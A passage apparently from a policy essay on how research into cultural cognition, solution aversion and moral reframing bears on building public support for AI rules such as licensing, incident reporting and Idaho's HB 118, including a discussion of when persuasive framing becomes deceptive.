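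Kahan and colleagues count this as a success because they aim to remove the hostility that distorts people's judgement, whatever people then conclude. That is reasonable when nobody knows who is right. But the article summarized published climate science, and the geoengineering story gave egalitarians no obvious reason to doubt it. A communicator who wanted more people to accept sound evidence would have persuaded more people in one group but fewer in the other.

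The control group, who read about traffic lights, were about as divided over the study as people who read about geoengineering. People who read the pollution story were more divided than the geoengineering readers, but they were more divided than the control group only among Americans. So an agreeable remedy divided people less than a disagreeable one, but no less than mentioning no remedy. Kahan and colleagues reply that people outside the experiment hear about climate science while they are arguing over what to do, so the control group doesn't match real life. The same is true of AI, since most news about its dangers comes with a proposal for dealing with them.

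Beliefs about climate change changed less than ratings of the study. Readers of the geoengineering story were slightly more worried about the climate than the control group, by 0.13 of a standard deviation. This counts against the fear that talk of a technical fix makes people complacent. But the gap in worry between the two cultural groups did not differ significantly from one story to another. Kahan and colleagues had not expected a single article to change firmly held views, and they took the ratings of the study as the decisive test. By that test, a remedy affects how people judge new evidence. The experiment did not test whether many such judgements would eventually add up to agreement about the risk.

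Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the premise of the experiment, published in a journal that year, was wrong. He argued that the invented news story bore no relation to mainstream scientific opinion on geoengineering, or even to the opinions of its advocates. The comparison still holds, because the aim was to see how people react to a story of that kind, but the objection limits how the result can be applied. An accurate story, emphasizing the uncertainties and dangers of geoengineering, might have appealed less to hierarchical individualists. A legislator would have the same problem if the only way to reassure individualists about a mandatory AI licence were to call it voluntary.

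### Solution aversion in climate, air pollution and crime

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime. In the best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement on warming from the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, along with a proposed remedy. The remedy was either government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, or new technology developed through the free market. Participants then estimated how much the planet would warm.

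According to press accounts, more Republicans accepted that the world would warm as much as scientists expected when the remedy was market technology than when it was taxation or regulation, though the figures differ. IFLScience reports 55 per cent against 22, and Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) reports 64 against 17. The remedy made no difference to Democrats.

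Even the smaller of these effects is very large. If opinions follow a bell curve, a rise from 22 to 55 per cent means the average Republican moved about 0.9 standard deviations, roughly five times as far as hierarchical individualists moved in the geoengineering experiment. The comparison is rough because the two teams measured different things in different groups. But large effects in early psychology experiments have often shrunk when other researchers repeated them, so Kahan's smaller figure is safer to plan with.

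Some of the difference may also come from how people answer surveys. A Republican who reads about green technology and then agrees that warming is serious may be expressing approval of the technology rather than a changed belief about warming.

Another of Campbell and Kay's studies, on air pollution, included only Republicans. Those with especially strong free-market views were more likely to accept the American Lung Association's warnings when the proposed policy suited those views, Bangor Daily News reports. This fits Campbell's claim that ideology matters apart from party membership, but it doesn't rule out group loyalty as a cause, since committed free marketeers may also have like-minded friends.

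In the crime study, which was about violence by intruders, the people who resisted the evidence were on the left. According to The NESS (2014), a science blog, supporters of gun control rated the problem as more severe when the proposed solution suited their views on guns than when it went against them. Gun-rights supporters showed the opposite tendency. Solution aversion is therefore not limited to conservatives. Most of the evidence on climate change concerns conservatives because they dislike the best-known remedies. With AI, who resists the evidence could depend on the policy proposed. For example, an egalitarian who distrusts large companies might play down a danger if the proposed remedy were self-regulation by those companies.

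### Winning support without changing beliefs

Relabeling a cost can be enough to change how people respond to it. In *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber (2010) asked 898 Americans to choose between otherwise identical products or services, one of which carried a surcharge for its carbon emissions. Some participants saw the surcharge described as a tax earmarked for environmental purposes, others as an offset. Republicans and independents were more willing to choose the more expensive option when the surcharge was called an offset, while Democrats' choices were much the same under either label. According to the researchers, this is because the word "tax" makes some people think of the arguments against paying before the arguments for it.

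This did not require anyone to change their opinion about the climate. But the experiment concerned consumer choices, and an offset that people can decline is less threatening than a legally required charge.

Moral reframing goes beyond changing a policy's label and argues for the policy using the values of its likely opponents. It usually draws on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to the other three. These categories differ from Kahan's scales, which hardly cover patriotism or purity.

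Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer ran the early experiments. In 2013 they presented environmental problems as contamination that people needed to clean up, which raised conservatives' concern for the environment to about the level of liberals' (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024, *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*). In 2015 they found that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay Americans were proud and patriotic than after reading an argument about equality. Liberals became more favourable to military spending when they read that the armed forces help poor people escape inequality.

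*Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer, 2023) reports a larger test with 4,138 people. Participants read about an invented Democratic presidential candidate with a left-wing economic programme. The candidate justified the programme by equality and social justice in one version, and by patriotism, family and tradition in another. The table shows how many points the patriotic version added to support for the candidate, compared with the equality version, on a scale from 0 to 100.

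| Respondents | Experiment with online volunteers (2,443 people) | Experiment with a national probability sample (1,695 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | +13 | +10 |
| Moderates | +5 | +4 |
| Liberals | −4 (not significant) | −3 (not significant) |
| Everyone | +5 | +4 |

The experiment with the national sample is strong evidence for this field, because Voelkel and colleagues registered their plan in advance and got nearly the same result as before. They also varied how left-wing the programme was, which had a small effect in the first experiment and no detectable effect in the second. The choice of values therefore mattered at least as much as the programme's content.

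In another version of the first experiment, the candidate mentioned no values. Conservatives supported this candidate about as little as the one who talked about equality. They apparently assumed that a left-wing candidate held left-wing values unless told otherwise. People may make a similar assumption about an AI law if its supporters describe it in purely technical terms, though an AI law has a less settled reputation than a Democratic candidate for president.

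The results were less clear when Voelkel and colleagues used a measure closer to a vote, asking participants to choose between the invented candidate and Donald Trump. In the first experiment, the patriotic version made conservatives more likely to choose the Democrat. In the second, it helped the candidate overall, but conservatives did not respond significantly more than others. The researchers suspect their samples were too small to detect such differences. Both experiments also used a fictional candidate who faced no opponent able to dispute the patriotic language. Support for a candidate is also weak evidence that conservatives came to see inequality as a more serious problem.

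### When moral frames entrench views or fail

Moral language can also strengthen the opinions people already hold. In two online experiments published in 2014, participants wrote arguments for political positions that the researchers had phrased in terms of the five moral foundations. A control group gave its opinions before writing. The first experiment, with 569 people, used conservative positions on issues like immigration and economic regulation. Conservatives became more conservative when the phrasing appealed to conservative values, but liberals did not move towards the conservative positions even when the phrasing appealed to liberal values.

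The second experiment used liberal positions. Phrasing that appealed to liberal values made liberals more liberal, and phrasing that appealed to conservative values moved conservatives towards the liberal view. Across the two experiments, both sides became more entrenched, but only conservatives were persuaded towards the opposing view. Participants had to compose arguments as well as read the phrases, so the wording alone may not have produced these effects. If it did, opponents of an AI law could use the same technique to strengthen the views of people who already agree with them.

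Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla count these experiments among the mixed evidence and cite several others in which moral reframing did not work as expected. But they also describe video messages that weakened American conservatives' anti-mask beliefs for at least a week, and a field experiment in which conversations about abortion, tailored to each person's stated values, made people more supportive of it. They cite one paper on the pandemic as a counterexample to the mask study.

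Feinberg and Willer suggest that some reframed messages fail because they are badly made. In their view, a message works only if it arouses the right moral emotion and sounds natural to the reader. They may be right, but if researchers judge a message's quality after they know the result, they could explain any failure this way. The explanation would be more convincing if independent readers rated each message before the experiment.

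Outside the laboratory, both sides of a dispute may appeal to the same value. *Moral Concerns and Policy Attitudes* (Clifford, Jerit and colleagues, 2015) examined the American debate on stem cell research between 2007 and 2010. Both sides appealed to care: supporters talked about the suffering of patients, and opponents talked about harm to embryos. The researchers combined 13,332 survey responses with a count of the moral arguments that appeared in the New York Times in the week of each response. People who cared most about suffering were more likely to support the research, but only if they followed politics closely enough to have heard the arguments. The supporters' arguments were also more persuasive than the opponents'. The respondents were volunteers, mostly liberal and highly educated, and the researchers could not control who read what. Even so, the study suggests that people don't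 connect a value to an unfamiliar policy until somebody makes the connection for them, and an opponent may do so first.

Advocates are not always willing to use their opponents' values. When Feinberg and Willer asked people to write a message to the other side, fewer than 10 per cent appealed to that side's values. But when Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to choose between two ready-made environmental messages for a conservative audience, 73 per cent chose the conservative one. Those who refused mainly wanted to stay true to their own beliefs. Most of them would presumably feel less uneasy about a message whose values they partly share.

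### Parallel updating

Cultural cognition implies that people with different values respond differently to the same evidence. The political scientist Alexander Coppock disputes this in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023). He argues from many survey experiments that persuasive information moves people in all groups in the same direction and by similar, usually small, amounts. On his account, they keep disagreeing because their views differed to begin with.

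This can look like bias. Suppose an egalitarian puts the chance of a serious AI accident at 80 per cent and an individualist puts it at 20 per cent. Both read a report that would be twice as likely to appear if the danger were real than if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence, each should double their odds. The individualist's odds go from 1 to 4 up to 2 to 4, or 33 per cent, and the egalitarian's go from 4 to 1 up to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. Both are now more worried, but they are still 56 percentage points apart. A pollster who surveyed them only after they read the report might conclude that the individualist had ignored it.

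Under identity-protective cognition, an individualist would give a report on AI risks less weight than an egalitarian would, or might even dismiss it as alarmism and become less worried. Guess and Coppock looked for this kind of reversal in three survey experiments, reported in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), and found no evidence of it. If they are right, explaining AI risks to individualists should do some good and is unlikely to backfire, even without a special frame.

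Each account explains some results better than the other. In the geoengineering experiment, participants' ratings of the study favour Kahan's account, because the two cultural groups moved in opposite directions. Their worry about the climate fits Coppock's account better, because it rose slightly overall and the gap between the groups did not change significantly. The effects of Voelkel's candidate differed too much across the political spectrum to count as strictly parallel movement, although no group moved significantly away from the candidate. Coppock's claim is also about information, not signals of group loyalty, and an appeal to patriotism may be closer to a signal.

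The nanotechnology result is harder to interpret. A balanced account gives reasons for both worry and hope, so there is no one direction in which it should move everyone's views. People who gave different weight to the two halves would come to disagree more, even if either half alone would have moved them all the same way. That still wouldn't explain why the weight they gave each half depended on their values, but cultural cognition offers an explanation.

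Campbell and Kay's findings pose a different problem for Coppock, because only the remedy varied and the scientific evidence stayed the same. Differences in which sources people trust could also explain the findings, as could identity protection or dislike of the remedy. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), James Druckman and Mary McGrath point out that people who sincerely want the truth may still trust different sources. A free-market Republican may suspect that scientists who call for regulation already wanted it, and may trust their data more when they recommend something else. Even if the suspicion is mistaken, this person is trying to be accurate. Separating this from motivated reasoning would require an experiment that changed the remedy while keeping readers' trust in the source constant.

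### Motivated numeracy and the wider record

Kahan has also argued that people who are good at reasoning use that skill to defend their group's position. The best-known evidence is *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, an experiment in which he, Ellen Peters and two colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a small, easily misread table of results to interpret. Some were told the table showed results for a skin cream, and others were told the same numbers were about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People with strong numerical skills did better than others on the skin cream version. On the gun ban version, they did much better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided.

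Later researchers have not been able to confirm this pattern. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find it in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, and neither did Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. These results weaken the claim that education in science and statistics makes cultural division worse. They don't refute the more basic claim that people judge evidence partly by whether they like its conclusion, because that claim doesn't depend on numerical skill. The geoengineering and solution-aversion results could both be correct even if motivated numeracy does not exist.

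Broader research on climate communication suggests that framing of any kind has modest effects. In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath (2016) found that arguments about economic benefits, health and community did no better than the usual arguments about climate risk. They did not tailor the arguments to each reader's values, so their result is less directly relevant to moral reframing. Jacob Rode and colleagues (2021) pooled 76 experiments in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* and found that the average intervention, whether framing or something else, shifted attitudes by about 0.08 of a standard deviation. Opinions on climate policy were harder to change than belief in climate change.

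## How can one rule be made acceptable to people with different values?

The average message in the climate experiments changed opinions only slightly, so a legislator who wants wide support for an AI rule may have to change more than the message. Scholars have developed four approaches. Moral reframing changes the argument for the rule. Multiple-meaning design, which Dan Kahan calls "expressive overdetermination", changes the rule itself. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreements" reduce what people have to agree on. The "clumsy solutions" of political scientist Marco Verweij and his colleagues change who designs the rule.

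| Approach | What changes | What it needs to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reframing | The argument that each audience hears | Believable speakers, and arguments that stay consistent when people compare them |
| Multiple-meaning design | The features of the rule | Features that each group notices and values, and that do not put another group off |
| Incompletely theorized agreement | How much the parties must agree on | A rule specific enough to apply while people still disagree about its purpose |
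| Clumsy solutions | Who takes part in the design | Real power for each outlook to alter the result |

### A different argument for each audience

Moral reframing is the easiest approach because nobody has to renegotiate the bill, and it has shifted conservatives' views on some issues. But most political messages are public, so people may see messages meant for a different audience.

*Costly Values* (Peterson and Simonovits, 2017) reports two survey experiments on how politicians justify their positions on tax. Justifications aimed at a particular group raised support in that group slightly, and the researchers could rule out large benefits. The same messages sometimes reduced the politician's support among people outside the group.

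A message's average effect depends on how many of the people who see it belong to its intended audience. Suppose it raises support by four points among that audience and lowers it by four points among everyone else. Average support rises by 3.2 points if 90 per cent of the people who see the message belong to the intended audience, but by only 0.8 points if 60 per cent do.

A message can appeal to one group without losing much support from another. In experiments by Voelkel and his colleagues, liberals hardly punished a left-wing candidate for talking about patriotism and family. But his economic programme still gave them a reason to support him, and an unfamiliar AI rule may not have that advantage. A single message that most people can accept is probably safer than several that each please one group.

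Advocates can give different audiences different reasons for the same rule without contradicting themselves. A reporting rule, for example, can protect families and also help careful companies compete with careless ones. Conflicting descriptions of the rule are more damaging. An advocate who tells business owners that a rule will cost them almost nothing, and tells critics of the industry that it will transform how companies behave, has probably misled one of the two audiences, and an opponent can easily expose the conflict by publishing both messages together.

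The speaker matters too. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla point out that participants in the experiments with the invented candidate also read about his personal principles, which matched the values in his argument. Conservatives may have liked him because he seemed to share those values. A well-known advocate with a different reputation could use the same words and sound insincere, so a campaign may need speakers who already hold the values it appeals to.

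### Supporters who will not pass the message on

Campaigns also depend on supporters to repeat their arguments, and some supporters dislike using the other side's moral language. When Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked liberals to address a conservative audience, most still chose the conservative environmental message. Participants rated their reasons on seven-point scales. The odds of choosing the liberal message rose by about half with each extra point for staying true to their own values and fell by about 40 per cent with each extra point for expecting their message to work.

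Participants who chose the conservative message rated how comfortable and sincere they felt about it at 3.09 on a five-point scale, slightly below the 3.27 they expected for the liberal message. In written comments, one participant who was not a conservative shared some of the message's values and was happy to use it, while others chose it because they thought conservatives were incapable of compassion. That opinion might well show in a real conversation.

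In a brief follow-up study in *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) had also offered people ready-made messages. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla report that 64 per cent of 171 liberals thought the reframed message would be more persuasive, and 80 per cent of those would use it. The figures for 105 conservatives were 85 and 94 per cent. So about half of the liberals and 80 per cent of the conservatives thought the reframed message would be more persuasive and were willing to use it.

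Speaking to opponents is different from posting a message where one's friends will see it. Gamez-Djokic, Mooijman and colleagues (2026) tested people's willingness to share messages in five online experiments, reported in *Navigating ideological divides in digital spaces*. They compared "individualizing" language, about rights, fairness and harm to individuals, with "binding" language, about loyalty, authority and purity. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*.

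The first two experiments, with 378 and 392 participants, concerned abortion. Participants read a message for or against abortion rights from an invented local organisation and said how willing they would be to share it on their social media accounts. Liberals were less willing to share the message for abortion rights when it was framed in terms of the sanctity of the family and social order than when it was framed in terms of autonomy and rights. Conservatives were about equally willing to share the message against abortion rights with either framing.

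Two larger experiments on immigration gave the same result. One, with 1,468 participants, used a message against separating immigrant families. The other, with 922, used a message for stronger border control. The researchers also varied who would see the endorsement, with some participants imagining a post that thousands could read and others imagining an anonymous platform. Liberals' reluctance was only slightly stronger in public, so fear of what friends might think can't be the whole explanation.

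In the last experiment, designed to find another explanation, 389 people read about companies that harmed the environment or dismissed complaints of sexual harassment. Liberals thought that sharing criticism in binding language would spread conservative values, and this belief was associated with less willingness to share it. This correlation does not establish that the belief caused the reluctance.

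These experiments do not show that conservatives are more flexible in general. Conservatives care about harm and fairness too, so the individualizing messages appealed to values they already held. A call for border control in the name of racial justice would have been a closer equivalent, and conservatives might have refused to share it. The participants were American online volunteers who leaned liberal. Most of the evidence concerned hypothetical posts, though Gamez-Djokic and colleagues also examined data from Twitter/X.

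The two lines of research suggest that supporters in an AI campaign could explain the rule to their own friends in their own words, while people who are comfortable with the other side's values could speak to that side.

### When arguing from someone else's values is honest

Supporters who refuse may also have an ethical point. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), the philosopher John Rawls discusses "reasoning from conjecture", which means arguing from premises that the listeners hold but the speaker does not. He thought this was legitimate if the speaker is open about it and does not claim to believe the premises. For example, an atheist can tell a Christian that Christian teaching seems to support a duty to report dangerous accidents, and explain why an atheist is raising the matter.

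Few campaign leaflets meet Rawls's standard, and a weaker one seems enough where nobody is likely to be misled. A business group can tell environmentalists that a rule will reduce pollution without adding that its members mainly want predictable costs. The group becomes deceptive when it encourages a false belief about itself, for example by claiming that it supports the rule out of love for nature.

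Pretending to share an audience's values does harm because people use shared values to decide whom to trust, as the vaccination experiment by Kahan and his colleagues suggested. An advocate who does this gains trust on false grounds, even if everything they say about the rule is true.

Advocates who are open about their own values can still deceive people with their arguments. Suppose an advocate tells individualists that licensing will increase competition, but privately believes it will entrench the largest AI companies. If the individualists shared this belief, their own values would count against the rule. An honest advocate has to believe that the argument is a good one for someone who holds the values it appeals to.

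By the same standard, advocates can leave out a minor drawback, but it is deceptive to omit a fact that would reverse the audience's judgement. For people who want public scrutiny of AI companies, one such fact is that New York's incident reports are confidential.

Manipulation is harder to define than lying. Sunstein suggests that an attempt to influence people is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their capacity to reflect. A patriotic argument that gives a reason, such as protecting a country's power grid, would usually pass this test. Disgusting images that repel readers before they learn what the rule requires would be more doubtful. The test poses a problem for moral reframing, which Feinberg and Willer believe works by arousing moral emotions. But emotion does not always prevent reflection. Anger at a company that concealed a fatal accident, for example,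 is a reasonable response to a relevant fact.

Some critics argue that the conservative values of loyalty, authority and purity are too closely associated with authoritarian attitudes to count as moral, or that appealing to them strengthens conservative ideology as a whole. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla answer that whether an appeal is moral depends on its context and the action it supports. For example, appealing to loyalty to encourage people to report dangerous failures is different from appealing to it to silence an employee who reports them.

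A campaign could check its messages by asking whether it would mind every audience reading all of them, along with its own reasons for wanting the rule. This would catch most of the deceptions described here and the inconsistencies that opponents would exploit.

### One policy with several meanings

Kahan developed multiple-meaning design in *The Cognitively Illiberal State* (2007) and related articles. In his view, people often resist a policy because it seems to signal a victory for their opponents' way of life. He recommends giving a policy enough meanings that several groups can each find their own values in it. Everyone hears about the same rule, so a campaign doesn't have to keep its audiences separate.

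One of Kahan's examples is the French abortion law of 1975. It began by affirming respect for human life from its beginning. It then allowed a woman to end a pregnancy in the first ten weeks, after a consultation, if her condition placed her in distress, and it let her judge whether it did. In his reading, religious traditionalists could see the law as honouring life and treating abortion as an exception, while supporters of women's rights could see it as leaving the decision to women.

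His other well-known example is tradable pollution permits, which the United States adopted for sulphur dioxide in 1990. The government limits total emissions and issues permits up to that limit, which companies can buy and sell. People who worry about industrial pollution get a binding limit, while individualists see a market and so may find it easier to accept that pollution is a problem.

Both examples are interpretations of history, and they do not separate the effect of the laws' several meanings from the effects of other events. The Catholic Church also kept opposing abortion after 1975. A policy's meaning can also change. When Democrats in Congress proposed a permit system for greenhouse gases in 2009, Republican opponents called it "cap and tax", and its market element did little to protect it.

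A feature added for one group may also put off another. In the geoengineering experiment, the story that made hierarchical individualists more willing to credit a climate study made egalitarian communitarians less willing. Lawmakers therefore can't assume that combining features that each appeal to one group will produce a policy that appeals to all of them. They would need to compare how people with each outlook react to the complete policy and to a simpler version.

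California's SB 53 could already appeal to people with different outlooks. Its fines and whistleblower protections suit critics of large companies, and its lack of a licensing requirement suits people who distrust regulators. Designing a rule to carry multiple meanings would help only if each group learned about the features it likes and could tolerate the rest.

### Agreement on a rule without agreement on the reasons

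*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) is mainly about judges. Judges with incompatible theories of law may agree on who should win a case, and they can often decide it without settling which theory is right. Members of the public can similarly support the same statute without agreeing on the best reason for it. People support protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

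Sunstein sees this as a form of mutual respect as well as a convenience. The losing side may win the next case, and nobody has officially rejected its deepest beliefs.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They worried about the division between researchers who work on AI's present harms and those who work on the long-term risks of much more capable systems. They argued that the two groups could cooperate on policies that served both aims while still disagreeing about which risks matter most. Incident reporting is a plausible candidate, because a record of failures could help either group. But their proposal was for specialists, who can read a bill and negotiate over it, whereas voters mostly hear about a bill from somebody who also gives them reasons to support or oppose it.

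Agreement on a rule among people with different values can fail when they apply it, and Sunstein's distinction between two kinds of incomplete agreement helps to explain when. People may agree on a specific action but not on the principle behind it, or they may agree on a principle, such as equality, but not on what it requires. Vague political agreement is usually of the second kind. For example, *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports that 96 per cent of state legislators surveyed supported careful management of AI. Supporting that principle doesn't commit them to any particular measure, such as requiring licences or reports.

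In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents represented simulated people in 1,000 discussions of how to govern "swarms" of AI agents. The simulated people were readily satisfied with general policy statements, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. When the researchers switched to a task in which the agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, the outcomes varied more. This is weak evidence about legislatures, since language models may be more agreeable than people, but a fixed budget forces choices that a general statement lets everyone avoid.

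Even a specific rule needs interpretation, and people who agreed on its text for different reasons may disagree about how to apply it in difficult cases. Under New York's law, a developer must report certain deceptive behaviour by a model if the behaviour shows a "materially" higher catastrophic risk. An official who supported the law to prevent disasters may read that word broadly, while one who supported it to reassure investors may read it narrowly.

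Legislators can reduce this danger by putting worked examples in the law, naming the body that will settle doubtful cases and setting a review date. But each extra detail gives someone a new reason to vote no. It is usually better to discover those objections before the bill passes than after the first serious incident, unless the sponsors think a weak law now will make a stronger one easier to pass later.

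### Giving each outlook a part in the design

In *Clumsy Solutions for a Complex World* (2006), an article about climate change, Verweij, Mary Douglas and colleagues argue that each of cultural theory's four groups (hierarchists, egalitarians, individualists and fatalists) notices something the others miss. A policy built on one outlook may look elegant, but it will overlook part of the problem and provoke people whose views it leaves out. A clumsy solution combines the competing views of the problem and how to address it.

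This goes further than consulting people about a finished draft. For an AI reporting rule, regulators, developers, independent engineers and groups representing the public might jointly decide what counts as an incident and who sees the reports. The result would probably be untidy, with some duties that a hierarchist would want and some freedoms that an individualist would want. Drafters using multiple-meaning design can produce a similar text, but they have to guess what other groups value, without those groups there to correct them.

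In an earlier paper, *Why Is the River Rhine Cleaner than the Great Lakes (Despite Looser Regulation)?* (2000), Verweij argued that companies along the Rhine cut their pollution further than the law required, partly because government and industry were less adversarial there than in the United States. This is one comparison between places that differ in many ways. The outcome also depended on companies being willing to do more than they had to, which a legislator can't assume of every AI developer.

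The most serious objection is that taking part does not give people equal influence. AI developers know more about their models than anyone else and can afford to attend every meeting. Giving every group a veto would let those who prefer no rule block any proposal, but without vetoes the majority can hear objections and ignore them. Fatalists are unlikely to volunteer at all, because they believe that nothing they do will matter.

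Anthis and colleagues found that even AI agents had unequal influence. In 5,947 simulated budget discussions, an agent moved the result further towards its user's preferences if the user had told it to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state preferences as numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Human groups may behave differently, but the finding is a warning that procedural details, such as speaking order, can favour some participants.

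The same researchers asked 746 people to try three ways of contributing to an AI safety budget. Participants discussed it directly with four AI agents, had an agent represent them in a discussion, or gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, but representation by an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. People seem to value a process in which somebody argues for them. However, no participant had to live under the resulting policy, and they might have quarrelled if the direct discussion had included other people.

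### What Idaho's HB 118 gained and lost

Bills often mix these approaches. With HB 118 in 2019, Idaho became the first American state to regulate AI in pretrial risk assessment tools by statute, as Jacobson and colleagues recount. These tools estimate whether a defendant is likely to miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. Reformers hoped they would reduce the use of money bail, under which defendants who cannot pay stay in jail.

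The bill originally required proof that a tool was free of bias, as well as openness about how it worked. At a committee hearing in February 2019, supporters argued that the tools let racial bias into decisions about release. Representative Hartgen, an opponent, denied that such bias existed. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defence lawyers, also opposed the bill, but because he thought money bail was the real injustice and that the bill would delay reform over a theoretical danger. There were also doubts about whether anyone could carry out the required validation.

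The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then put more emphasis on another complaint, that outsiders could not tell how much weight a tool gave to each factor. The committee passed the bill narrowly, and Chaney offered to amend it. Legislators removed the requirement to show that tools were free of bias but kept the public's right to inspect the documents behind the tools, with no exception for trade secrets. The amended bill passed unanimously.

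The bill thus went from a narrow committee vote to no opposition. Since Republicans dominated the legislature, Chaney presumably had to win over sceptics in his own party more than Democrats. The sponsors changed the argument and the bill together, so the result can't simply be credited to the word "transparency". A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union had also told the committee about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, which interested some earlier opponents. The simplest explanation for the final vote is that the sponsors had removed the clause that opponents disliked.

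The law's supporters had different aims. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, was central to drafting and amending the bill. He told the committee to leave racial bias to academics if necessary, but to require transparency regardless. Bail insurers lose business when courts release defendants without money bail, so they had a commercial reason to hinder the tools' use. A civil liberties group and an insurer could both support public inspection without agreeing on why, much as Sunstein describes.

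The amendment removed the duty to show that a tool was unbiased, so a biased tool could comply with the law as long as its documents were open. Somebody outside the government would have to obtain those documents, find the bias and persuade officials to act on it. Inspection makes this possible, and the ban on trade secrecy is a substantial protection, but a defendant in jail has little time or expertise to do this.

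It is unclear how much protection the deleted clause would have given. Statisticians define an unbiased score in several ways, and in 2016 Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved that, except in special cases, no score can meet some of the most natural definitions all at once when groups reoffend at different rates. A lenient court might have accepted almost any evidence, while a strict one might have found that no tool qualified. The strict ruling would have pleased the bail insurers and left more defendants in jail because they couldn't afford bail, which was roughly Manweiler's objection.

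A narrower duty, such as requiring the state to publish each tool's error rates by race before using it, could have kept some of the protection. Legislators who denied that racial bias existed might have rejected that too. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on mild measures can be a "pseudo-consensus", in which one side sees a first step and the other sees a way to avoid anything stronger. Idaho's unanimous vote is therefore poor evidence that its legislators agreed about bias in algorithms.

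### Telling reframing, redesign and concession apart

Sponsors of an AI bill can sort changes meant to win support into reframings, redesigns and concessions. Before negotiating, they should write down which harm the rule is supposed to prevent, and for whom. A change that leaves everyone's duties, rights and powers the same is a reframing. A change that alters any of them is a redesign if the new version protects people from the original harm at least as well as the old one, and a concession if it doesn't.

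| Change | Do duties, rights or powers change? | Protection against the original harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a reporting duty "transparency" instead of "accountability" | No | The same | Reframing |
| Replacing limits on each factory with tradable permits for the same total | Yes | The same for total pollution, but possibly worse near some factories | Redesign, if the harm comes from the total |
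| Removing the bias-free requirement from Idaho's HB 118 | Yes | Weaker against biased tools | Concession |
| Making AI incident reports confidential | Yes | Better if companies report more, worse if the aim was public scrutiny | Either |

The harm has to be written down first because sponsors can otherwise redefine it as they go. The amendment to HB 118 gave up a large part of the bill's purpose if that purpose was to prevent racial bias, but almost none of it if the purpose was to end secrecy. Chaney, the bill's sponsor, moved from the first purpose towards the second while he was changing the text, so by the end the bill seemed to do everything he wanted.

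Some questions cannot be answered from a rule's text alone, such as whether confidentiality will lead AI companies to report more failures. A legislature may have to try it and count the reports. A concession can be worth making if a bill would otherwise fail. For example, public inspection without a bias test may be much better than neither. But sponsors who describe a concession as a change of wording hide the loss from supporters who wanted the deleted clause and may have to campaign for it again.

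## How can licensing, incident reporting and compute reporting be presented to each worldview?

Explaining an AI rule is enough to answer an objection that rests on a mistake, such as a small-firm founder's fear of a duty that applies only to developers with revenues above $500 million. If the objection describes the rule correctly, a clearer explanation will only confirm it, and the rule's supporters have to change the rule or accept that some people will oppose it.

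People with the same score on one of Kahan's scales can still disagree about regulators, so it is hard to predict who will raise which objection. The arguments in the tables below are inferences from what each outlook values, and a campaign would have to check them with real audiences.

### Licensing

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal gave several groups reasons to support their 2025 bill on testing advanced AI. The press release, Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), criticises unchecked risks from "Big Tech companies" and mentions national security, civil liberties and labour protections. Hawley called the programme "common-sense testing and oversight" in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Brad Carson, president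 of the advocacy group ARI, also mentioned families.

The U.S. Senate bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), does not fully support these claims. It counts a "significant erosion" of healthy labour markets as an adverse AI incident, so the Department of Energy would collect data on that risk, but the bill gives workers no new protection. The department's tests would also be classified, and the bill does not require the department to publish the results, although the release promises "real transparency".

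Individualists might like that the bill expires after seven years unless Congress renews it. They would probably dislike its instruction to draw up options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". An advocate who mentions the expiry but not the nationalization option leaves out a fact that could change their minds.

| Standpoint | Strongest reason to support licensing | Strongest objection | What could answer the objection |
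|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A responsible authority should approve a dangerous technology before its release | Officials with little expertise would overrule the people who understand the models | A rule change: a specialist body with qualified staff |
| Egalitarian | The company has to show that its model is safe, so the people at risk do not have to prove that it is dangerous | The largest companies would shape the tests and use them to keep rivals out | A rule change: independent testers, published methods and relief for small firms |
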